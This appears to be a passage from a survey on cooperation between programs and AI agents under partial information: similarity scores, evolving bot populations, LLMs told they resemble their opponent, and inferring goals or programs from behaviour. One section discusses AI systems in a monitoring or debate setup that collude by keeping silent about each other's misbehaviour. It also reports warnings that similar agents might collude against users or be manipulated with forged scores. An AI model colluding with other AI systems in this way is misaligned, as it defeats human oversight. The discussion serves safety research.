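The theorem is about equilibria, and a changing population can behave differently. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) discusses a game in which each player submits a tag from 1 to 100 and a rule for responding to the other player's tag. Players can keep their tag and change their rule, so everyone defects in every equilibrium. In simulations of evolving populations, however, some cooperation can survive. By chance, the carriers of one tag cooperate with each other and multiply.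 Eventually a defector with the same tag appears and takes over, but by then another cooperative group may have formed around a new tag.

### Eight programs with full information

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information cooperation needs, using a set of eight programs. Four of them are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four run the opponent against simple programs and respond to what they see:

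- **TitForTatBot** copies what the opponent does against CooperateBot.
- **DBot** does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot.
- **OBot** cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- **EBot** defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent.

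The payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for its victim.

With full information, the game has three groups of equilibria. In one group the players always cooperate, and in another they always defect. The third has only one equilibrium, in which each player picks CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each averages 1.5 points.

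In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DUPOC at least one time in nine, and DUPOC is the only program that appears in all of these equilibria. It is needed to deter exploitation. For instance, if a player chose CooperateBot more than two-thirds of the time, the other player could earn more than 2 by submitting DefectBot. TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot, but OBot can exploit TitForTatBot. None of the eight programs can exploit DUPOC.

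The researchers then simulated populations in which programs become more common when they earn more than average. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and every population ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in 955 of them, and survived alone in only eight. The three programs all cooperate with each other, so once the exploiters are gone they earn the same and none displaces the others.

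This result depends somewhat on which programs take part. Removing CUPOD made no difference. Adding two "troll" programs, one that defects only against DUPOC and one that defects only against CUPOD, reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. The first troll rewards DefectBot by cooperating with it, while punishing DUPOC. Also adding CIMCIC and another program that reasons about the consequences of its own action brought the share back to 100%. All four sets contain DUPOC and overlap heavily, so they are a limited test of how much the result depends on the choice of programs.

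The result also depends on an unproven assumption. DUPOC's outcomes against EBot and DBot both depend on the open question about failed searches. Duclaux and colleagues assume that the necessary proofs don't fit within DUPOC's limit, so DUPOC exploits both programs. When they assumed the opposite, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped, so cooperation was still the usual outcome but no longer certain.

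### How much information is enough

To blur the information, Duclaux and colleagues used two measures of how alike two programs are. The behavioural measure counts the opponents against which the programs act differently. The syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

If the opponent is really *p*, the belief gives each program *q* a probability proportional to

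e^(−*d*(*p*, *q*)/*T*),

where *d* is the distance between the two programs and *T* sets the amount of blur. When *T* is close to 0, nearly all the probability falls on the real opponent. When *T* is very large, all eight programs are about equally likely.

Blurring the signal of a program's behaviour can make the program look worse than it is. Under the convention about failed searches, DUPOC acts differently from DefectBot against three of the eight programs and differently from CooperateBot against five, so a blurred signal makes it look more like DefectBot.

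The researchers measured transparency as the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, that uncertainty is 3 bits. A signal with a transparency of 0.48 removes 1.44 bits on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice between three equally likely programs.

At a caution of 0.8 and a behavioural transparency of 0.47, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Other levels of caution had similar jumps at different points:

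| Caution | Transparency needed, behavioural | Transparency needed, syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information, and programs that require certainty need full transparency. With the syntactic signal, programs need less transparency than with the other kind when caution is low, but more when it is 0.8 or 0.9.

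Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of low behavioural transparency. In those ranges, they cycled endlessly among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot, and about a fifth of encounters ended in mutual cooperation. Above the threshold, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but no simulated population ended in it.

The jump is sharp because each program changes its action only when a total crosses its level of caution, so a tiny change in the signal can switch several programs at once. The clean thresholds depend on the convention about failed searches. If the proofs do fit, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between.

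A more basic limitation is that the programs use their assigned probabilities as given, even though the formula always gives the real opponent the highest one. A program that acted on the most likely candidate would therefore identify its opponent at any transparency above zero. The thresholds show how much uncertainty this particular rule can tolerate, rather than the minimum information that could support cooperation.

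### When cooperation is collusion

Duclaux and colleagues did this work largely because cooperation between AI systems can be bad for everyone else. Some proposals for keeping AI systems safe have them check each other's work or argue against each other before a human judge. Suppose each of two systems gains by reporting the other's misbehaviour, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting. They are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the "cooperative" outcome is that neither reports anything.

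In this setting, the people in charge want the systems to defect against each other. If the experiments are a good guide, they should limit what the systems can learn about one another. This precaution is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from eight short programs. Duclaux and colleagues expect to see the same effect in leading language models, though they acknowledge a large gap between those models and the short programs.

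### Cooperation from a single number

Oesterheld and Treutlein's team earlier studied an even simpler kind of partial information. Each player submits a policy, and before acting, each policy receives one number that measures how different the two policies are. A trusted third party might supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that the same code base produced them both.

The paper's main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating gives the other player *G* points and defecting gives oneself 1 point. With *G* = 3, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each player submits only a threshold. Each player's policy then receives a reported difference, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. The policy cooperates if the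 reported difference is no greater than its own threshold.

If Alice and Bob both choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the error never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate. Suppose Alice lowers her threshold to 0.9 in order to defect a little more:

1. The gap is now 0.1, so Alice cooperates only if her error is at most 0.8. She defects 20% of the time, which earns her 0.2 points.
2. Bob cooperates only if his error is at most 0.9. He defects 10% of the time, which costs Alice 0.3 points.

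Alice's average falls from 3 to 2.9. In general, lowering her threshold by a small amount δ gains her 2δ but loses her *G*δ, because becoming less cooperative also makes her less similar to Bob. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if *G* is at least 2.

But this equilibrium exists only if the temptation to defect is small enough. With the usual payoffs of 5 for a lone defector and 1 for mutual defection, the same change would raise Alice's average from 3 to 3.08, so the equilibrium would disappear.

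Larger errors don't necessarily matter, because if the errors double in size, the players can double their thresholds and get the same outcomes. But if errors can be arbitrarily large, no equilibrium has both players cooperating every time. Forged scores are a more serious problem. Suppose *G* = 3 and a player who always defects can forge the other policy's input so that it shows a difference of zero with probability *m*. The defector then averages 1 + 3*m*, which is more than 3 if the forgery works more than two times in three.

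Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a suitable measure of difference, even one with only two values, gives the same kind of folk theorem as full source access. The proof is less impressive than the result because its measure is 0 when the other player submits exactly the agreed policy and 1 otherwise, so the measure in effect does CliqueBot's comparison for the players.

More natural measures of similarity allow fewer outcomes, which helps with the problem of too many equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues consider symmetric games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. They assume, among other things, that the measure treats both players alike and that nothing looks more similar to a policy than its own copy. Under these assumptions, any equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every other gives them equal payoffs. The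 intuition is that a player with the lower payoff could often gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy. The result doesn't extend to all games. If two cooperators also have to play a game of chicken to divide their gains, similarity gets them to cooperate but doesn't determine which of them swerves.

### Training networks to recognise similar networks

Finding the cooperative equilibrium is easy when a policy is a single threshold. To make it harder, Oesterheld and colleagues designed a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating is a complicated task. Each player's action is a function with ten inputs and three outputs, and the player cooperates to the extent that this function resembles a target function. Full mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and full mutual defection gives each −5. The players were small neural networks with about 9,000 parameters, and each received a noisy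 measure of how much its outputs differed from the other's.

The two networks took turns learning, each adjusting to the other's current behaviour. Starting from random parameters, they generally ended up defecting, and they averaged −5.26 over 26 runs. A policy of cooperating only with similar opponents is the best reply to a copy of itself, but defecting is better against an opponent that doesn't respond to similarity, so neither network benefited from learning the policy first.

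The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. This taught it to cooperate when the reported difference was small and to defect more as the difference grew. When the pretrained networks then learned against each other, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average score over all 28 runs was −2.77, and the two players' scores usually differed very little.

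The experiment shows that such equilibria exist for neural networks and that ordinary training can stay near them. It is weaker evidence that networks would find them on their own, because the networks are more or less taught the solution in pretraining. Even after pretraining, they cooperated less once they began adjusting to each other. LOLA, the method that accounts for an opponent's learning, sometimes found similar policies without pretraining, but its success depended heavily on the random starting point.

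### Telling language models that they are alike

Language models can respond to a similarity score without special training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their opponent, from 0% to 100%, before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%, and the older GPT-4o acted largely at random.

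The cooperating models mostly reasoned that cooperation was in their own interest. Kundu and colleagues describe this reasoning with a number *b*, the probability that the other player would make the same change as oneself. Suppose two players are cooperating and one considers defecting. With the usual payoffs, it expects

5(1 − *b*) + 1*b* = 5 − 4*b*,

which is less than 3 if *b* is above one half. Kundu and colleagues obtain the same threshold for their own version of the game.

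This argument differs from the one about thresholds, in which Alice changes the reported difference, and therefore Bob's behaviour, by lowering her threshold. A language model that has already received its score can't change that score or the other model's choice by cooperating. To justify cooperating, it has to treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar model will choose, as evidential decision theory recommends. Causal decision theory recommends defecting at any score, and GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason that way.

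The models also relied too much on the score. Kundu and colleagues told them that it came from one of several tests, including moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires, and comparisons of random coin tosses or die rolls. The choice of test made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score measured only chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly identified those scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%.

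Scores from real tests can mislead too. Five of the models all rated one another as highly similar after seeing each other's answers and reasoning, even though one of them, GPT 5.4 mini, defects whatever the score. Two models can give the same answers on a personality questionnaire and still play the Prisoner's Dilemma differently. If Bob can change how his agent plays without changing its test answers, the score gives Alice no protection, by the same argument that applies to black-box testing. Kundu and colleagues also warn that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate agents, and that similar agents might collude against their users.

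### Players who may be partly seen through

A player can also have partial information about what another player is about to do, without access to that player's program. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) study "translucent" players, who believe that if they changed their plans, others might notice.

One example is two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued costs a large penalty *p*. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the usual theory predicts that both will sue. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. If a firm believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would then sue as well, it expects *r* − ε*p* from suing and 0 from leaving the other firm alone, so it holds back if ε*p* is greater than *r*. With a reward of $1 million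 and a penalty of $20 million, it holds back if the probability of a leak is above 5%.

With the usual payoffs, a player who plans to defect against a cooperator has an expected payoff of 5 − 4ε, so cooperating is better if ε is above one half. The calculation is the same as for similar language models, but here the player's decision would cause the other's response. *Translucent Players* (2016) applies the idea to cooperation in social dilemmas more generally. Halpern and Pass suggest that people may be translucent too, since guilt can show on a person's face, and that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

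Halpern and Pass replace access to source code with a player's beliefs about how others would react if that player changed plans. They ask which actions remain possible if every player is rational, believes the others would stay rational even if that player switched actions, believes the others believe this, and so on. They find that a player can rule out an action only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other action. The players can then remove such actions and repeat the test on those that remain.

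In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this test doesn't rule out cooperation, because cooperating can earn 3 while defecting can earn as little as 1. It doesn't rule out defection either. The theory allows a wide range of beliefs about leaks and doesn't require them to be accurate, so it shows that rational players could cooperate but doesn't predict that they will.

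## Inferring goals or programs from behaviour

Sometimes an agent knows another agent only from a record of its past actions. To predict the other's next action, it has to infer an explanation for the record. It can look for a goal that would make the past actions sensible or a program that would have produced them.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

Planning starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, run this process in reverse with Bayes' rule:

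P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(actions | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. To calculate P(actions | goal), the observer needs a theory of how agents pursue goals. Baker and colleagues assume that agents usually take efficient routes but sometimes make mistakes, and that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

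Suppose Bob is crossing a room towards one of two exits, A in the top right corner or B in the bottom right. A wall rises from the bottom edge of the room. Bob can go around the top of the wall or through a gap in it. To keep the example short, treat this as a single choice, in which the probability of each route is proportional to e^(−β × steps). The number β measures how reliably Bob picks the shorter route. With β = 0.5:

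| Bob's goal | Steps around the wall | Steps through the gap | Chance that he goes around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit A | 10 | 12 | 73% |
| Exit B | 14 | 10 | 12% |

If both exits seemed equally likely at first and Bob goes around the wall, the probability that he wants exit A rises to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), or 86%. Without the gap, he would have to go around the wall to reach either exit, so the probability would stay at 50%.

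The observer can then predict Bob's next move by averaging over the two goals. If someone heading for A would turn right at the end of the wall 90% of the time, and someone heading for B only 10%, Bob will turn right with probability 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1, or about 79%.

The result depends heavily on how rational the observer thinks Bob is. With β = 2, the same walk makes exit A more than 99.9% likely. With β = 0, the observer assumes Bob picks routes at random, and so learns nothing from the walk.

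In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through simple mazes, paused each one partway, and asked how likely each marked goal was. The model that best matched their answers allowed the dot to change its goal occasionally. When a dot ignored a shortcut to one goal, people thought that goal less likely. The experiment is good evidence about how people interpret movement, but not about how well goal inference predicts real agents, because the researchers designed the paths and compared the model with people's judgments.

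### When the other agent is predicting too

The dot's movement in the maze does not depend on the observer, but another player in a game may be trying to predict the observer too. The observer then has to consider what that player believes about the observer's beliefs.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) handles this with interactive POMDPs. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of planning under uncertainty. The agent can't see the full state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In an interactive POMDP, the agent also assigns probabilities to different models of the other agent.

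Models of another agent can be intentional or subintentional. Intentional models attribute beliefs and preferences to the agent, as in Dennett's intentional stance. Subintentional models describe only its behaviour. The simplest subintentional model treats every action as equally likely. A finite-state machine, such as the two-state machine that plays tit for tat, is more powerful.

Their example is a game with two doors. One hides a prize worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger that makes the player lose 100. Alice can give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After two growls from the left, the tiger is behind the left door with probability 97%, and opening the door on the right gains her 6.7 points on average. But whenever a player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. If Bob has opened a door since the growls, Alice's information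 is useless, and she will lose 45 points on average if she opens a door. She can hear doors creak, though not reliably, so it helps her to work out whether Bob was confident enough to open one. If Bob is reasoning about her in the same way, she also has to consider what he thinks she believes.

This reasoning can continue without end, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop it at a fixed depth. At the bottom level, an agent treats other agents as noise in the environment. At the next level, it considers models of such agents, and so on. With *M* models at each level and *l* levels, the agent has to solve on the order of *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Each POMDP can be very hard to solve, and no algorithm can exactly solve every POMDP with an infinite planning period. Subintentional models take less computation because a finite-state machine has no beliefs that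 need to be modelled in turn.

An agent that cuts off the reasoning can also make errors against an opponent that reasons more deeply. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of two mice racing for a piece of cheese that they can smell but not see. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other can't tell from the movement alone whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

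Interactive POMDPs also assume that agents can't access each other's source code. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi treat it as part of an agent's autonomy that others can't directly observe its beliefs, preferences or decision procedure.

### Writing programs that would explain the record

People often predict each other without thinking about goals. A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing doesn't need to know where that person is going. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, use this example to introduce ROTE, short for "Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables", which looks for a program that fits the observed actions. It works as follows:

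1. A language model receives the record of what the agent saw and did. In some versions, it first summarises the record in ordinary language.
2. The model writes 30 Python programs that could have produced the record. Its instructions ask for short, fast programs that move between a limited number of internal states.
3. Each program gets a starting weight equal to the probability that the language model gave to its text.
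4. ROTE multiplies this weight by 1 − ε for each past action that the program gets right. For each action it gets wrong, ROTE multiplies by ε divided by the number of other available actions. The small number ε allows for occasional departures from the program.
5. The model writes replacements for programs that fit very badly.
6. ROTE runs the programs on the current situation and predicts the action with the most weight behind it.

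Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. A correct prediction then multiplies a program's weight by 0.9, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. If one program gets 19 of 20 past actions right and another gets 15, the first program's weight increases relative to the second's by a factor of 45⁴, or about 4.1 million.

The formula has no explicit penalty for length, but it favours shorter programs indirectly because every extra token multiplies the starting weight by a probability below 1. If each token had a probability of one half, a program that was 22 tokens shorter would start with about 4.2 million times as much weight, just enough to cancel the advantage in the example. Jha and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when the programs were shorter on average.

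They tested ROTE in three settings:

- **Scripted agents:** ten hand-written state machines moved around a small grid with walls and coloured blocks. Some patrolled back and forth, while others planned the shortest path to a block and carried it somewhere.
- **Human players:** ten people controlled an agent in the same kind of grid.
- **Household agents:** language models controlled simulated robots doing chores, such as putting away toys. The methods had to predict which of 19 high-level tools, such as "pick" or "explore", the agent would use next.

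One alternative was behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network to imitate recorded actions. Another was to ask a language model for the next action. The third, AutoToM, infers goals by using a language model to propose possible goals and beliefs and inverse planning to weigh them. The table shows each method's best result across three small language models. It omits behaviour cloning, which ROTE also beat in all three settings. The last row gives the score for uniform guessing.

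| Method | Scripted agents | Human players | Household agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 30–33% | 54% |
| Asking a language model | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Guessing | 17% | 17% | 5% |

The grid results are averages over several future steps, while the household results are for a single step. The paper claims improvements of up to 50%. For scripted agents, ROTE's 52% is 18 percentage points above the 34% from asking a language model, or about 50% higher in relative terms.

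ROTE was slower than asking a model for a single prediction, because it had to write the programs first. For long sequences it was far faster, since it could rerun the same programs at every step.

### How far the tests favoured programs

State machines generated all the data in the first setting, and ROTE prompted the language model to look for state machines. ROTE's success there shows that it can recover state machines when they produced the behaviour, but not that other agents can be described by state machines.

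The human players are only a weak test of ROTE, because Jha and colleagues asked them to act out the same ten scripts as the state machines. The players never saw the code and interpreted the scripts themselves, so their behaviour was noisier than the state machines'. But they were still told to follow a routine, so the experiment doesn't show how well ROTE would predict people pursuing their own aims.

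The household setting is a better check because its agents received tasks instead of hand-written state machines. ROTE still did best, although predicting which tool the robot will use next is much easier than predicting what it will do with that tool. Forcing ROTE's programs into a strict state-machine form lowered its accuracy here, and Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning might suit such agents better.

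The comparison with AutoToM is a fair criticism of one goal-inference method running on small models, but it is weak evidence about goal inference in general. AutoToM did no better than guessing for human players and household agents, and with two of the three language models it scored exactly zero in every setting. A method that inferred the wrong goals should still be right occasionally, so AutoToM probably failed to produce usable predictions.

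People also predicted the human players' moves, and on average ROTE did about as well as them. ROTE was more accurate on some repetitive routines, such as moving up and down. People were better on tasks with a clear purpose, such as taking all the pink blocks to a corner, although they had watched three extra examples of each player.

### Letting the data choose

An observer can use a system's behaviour to decide whether to look for a goal or a program. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate whether the system is better described as pursuing a goal, in which case they call it an agent, or as mapping inputs directly to outputs, in which case they call it a device.

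Their test uses a triangle that moves around a grid containing four balloons. A device chooses its next move by looking up its last move and the kind of cell in front of it in a table. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route but sometimes makes a mistake. Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds of description equal probability at the start. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

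Each term on the right is an average over every agent or device of that kind. There are about 280 trillion possible deterministic tables for a device, and most of them predict any given path badly. The device description therefore predicts a path well only if a few simple reactions, repeated many times, explain most of it.

| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
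| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The long detour is less efficient than the direct path but is stronger evidence of a goal. The balloon was hard to reach, and a device would have needed many unexplained moves to get there. Random movement counts as a device only because the agent description predicts it slightly worse than the device description, though neither predicts it well.

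In another test, the triangle approached one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It counted as an agent if the model allowed goals to change, and as a device if the model didn't. A triangle that followed the walls counted as a device, but the four goals didn't include keeping to the walls. The paper calls its definition of agency relative because whether something counts as an agent depends on which goals and devices the observer considers.

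Orseau and colleagues also discuss the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The network can choose good moves without any search, so it works like a device. But "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. This short description leaves out weaknesses like the one that made KataGo, another Go program, lose to the ring attack.

The distinction between agents and devices is less clear if a device can be any program. A program can contain a planner and a goal, as some of Jha and colleagues' scripts did. If only length counts, describing an agent as a program therefore adds at most a fixed length, that of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the program's running time, so that a device description is penalised for any planning it contains.

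### Every program has a goal that fits

Later work shows how much this method depends on limiting the list of goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that for any system, some combination of a goal and beliefs about the environment would make its complete behaviour optimal. Complete behaviour here means the probability of every output after every possible history.

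They also prove that a system is deterministic if and only if some such combination makes its behaviour the only optimal one. Any deterministic program's behaviour is uniquely optimal if the program believes that it will lose all chance of success the moment it does anything other than what it actually does. Random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal, because each of the deterministic behaviours it mixes would do just as well.

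By this standard, a triangle running in circles is a perfectly rational agent that believes it must run in circles. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* calls the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to identify agents by their behaviour. The gridworld results still stand, because Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals, none of them this contrived. But they depend on that choice of goals, since behaviour alone can't separate agents from devices. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* has no way to measure which of the many possible goals is more natural or useful, and it names this as a crucial gap in its framework.

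### Many explanations for one record

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's goals, even when the observer knows the environment. They split an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which chooses actions given that reward function. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A chess player who makes excellent moves may want to win and choose well, or may want to lose and choose as badly as possible.

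A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Three of the simplest explanations for any behaviour are:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces these actions regardless.
- The agent gets a reward for exactly these actions and always takes the most rewarding one.
- The agent gets a penalty for exactly these actions and always takes the worst one available.

An account that gives a real person sensible goals and particular biases will usually be longer than any of these. Watching the person for longer doesn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict every action. They conclude that the observer must also assume something about what people want or how they reason. People presumably share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

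All these explanations predict the same actions while the agent stays the same, so any of them will do until it changes. Their predictions differ if the agent becomes better at planning. The chess player who wants to win will play even better, while the one who wants to lose will start losing.

A simple action can also fit several ordinary goals. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. The run fits all three, and an observer can tell the goals apart only if someone moves the cheese or offers the mouse something else. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that an observer is often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, whereas we can usually assume that a dog wants food and work out from its actions where it thinks the food is.

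Programs have the same problem. Suppose Alice and Bob have both cooperated for ten rounds of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. At least four simple programs for Bob fit this record perfectly. The table shows what each would do if Alice defected once, in round 11, and then cooperated again:

| Bob's program | Round 11 | Round 12 | Round 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | C | C | C |
| Tit for tat | C | D | C |
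| Grim trigger | C | D | D |
| Cooperates ten times, then defects | D | D | D |

The record gives Alice no reason to prefer one of these over another, so her prediction depends entirely on how plausible she found each one beforehand. She could defect in round 11 to learn more, but if Bob's program is grim trigger, she will lose his cooperation permanently.

*RevengeBench* (2026) tests language models on a version of this task: reconstructing an opponent's program from its behaviour in a game. The models have to submit programs of their own that steer the game into situations that reveal how the opponent's program works, because they can't give it arbitrary inputs.

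### Which explanation carries over to new situations

An inferred goal is more useful than an inferred program when the surroundings change and the agent plans. Suppose Bob has walked through the gap to exit B every day, and today someone has blocked it. A program that only records his usual turns predicts that he will walk into the obstruction. An observer who has inferred his goal expects him to go around the wall, although he has never done so. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe use inferred goals this way in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, to predict what an agent will do in new situations or under new constraints.

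A program is more useful when the agent follows a routine or makes the same mistake repeatedly. To test this, Jha and colleagues gave ROTE 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour, then had it predict the agent's next ten actions on a different map. ROTE kept the programs and weights from the first map, and although its accuracy fell, it still beat the other methods. "Follow the wall anticlockwise" works on any map with walls, whereas an observer looking for a destination would find none. A program that captures how an agent misjudges one position may also predict the same error in the next, while a goal-based model predicts that the agent will choose well.

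A reconstructed program could contain a planner and so predict both routines and detours. The planner would need the right goal, though, which brings back all the ambiguity of inferring goals from behaviour.

### Why a reconstruction can't replace the source code

Suppose Alice has reconstructed Bob's program from his past games. She now faces him in a single Prisoner's Dilemma and submits a program that cooperates if the reconstruction would cooperate with it. If the reconstruction would cooperate, Bob can submit a new program that defects. The reconstruction depends only on his past games, so Alice's program still cooperates and he gets a payoff of 5. Because this deviation is undetectable, mutual defection is again the only equilibrium outcome if neither player randomises.

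A more accurate reconstruction would still have this problem. ReaderBot, which asks a language model about its opponent, could support cooperation despite random errors because the model's answer depended on the program that Bob submitted. A reconstruction may have predicted 99% of Bob's past moves, but it doesn't change when he submits a different program. A proof that the reconstruction cooperates would have the same weakness.

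Even if Bob had to keep his old program, its record might not show how it would respond to the program Alice should submit. Suppose he has always used CliqueBot, and it has never played against a copy of itself. It has defected in every game, so the obvious inference is that it always defects. If Alice had the source code, she could submit a copy and both would get 3, but she can't tell from the record that any program would make Bob's cooperate, let alone which one.

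If Alice and Bob expect to meet again, Bob's defection will become part of his record, and Alice can respond to it in later games. This can make cooperation worthwhile for him, as in any repeated game, but it gives him no reason to cooperate in a game he knows is their last.
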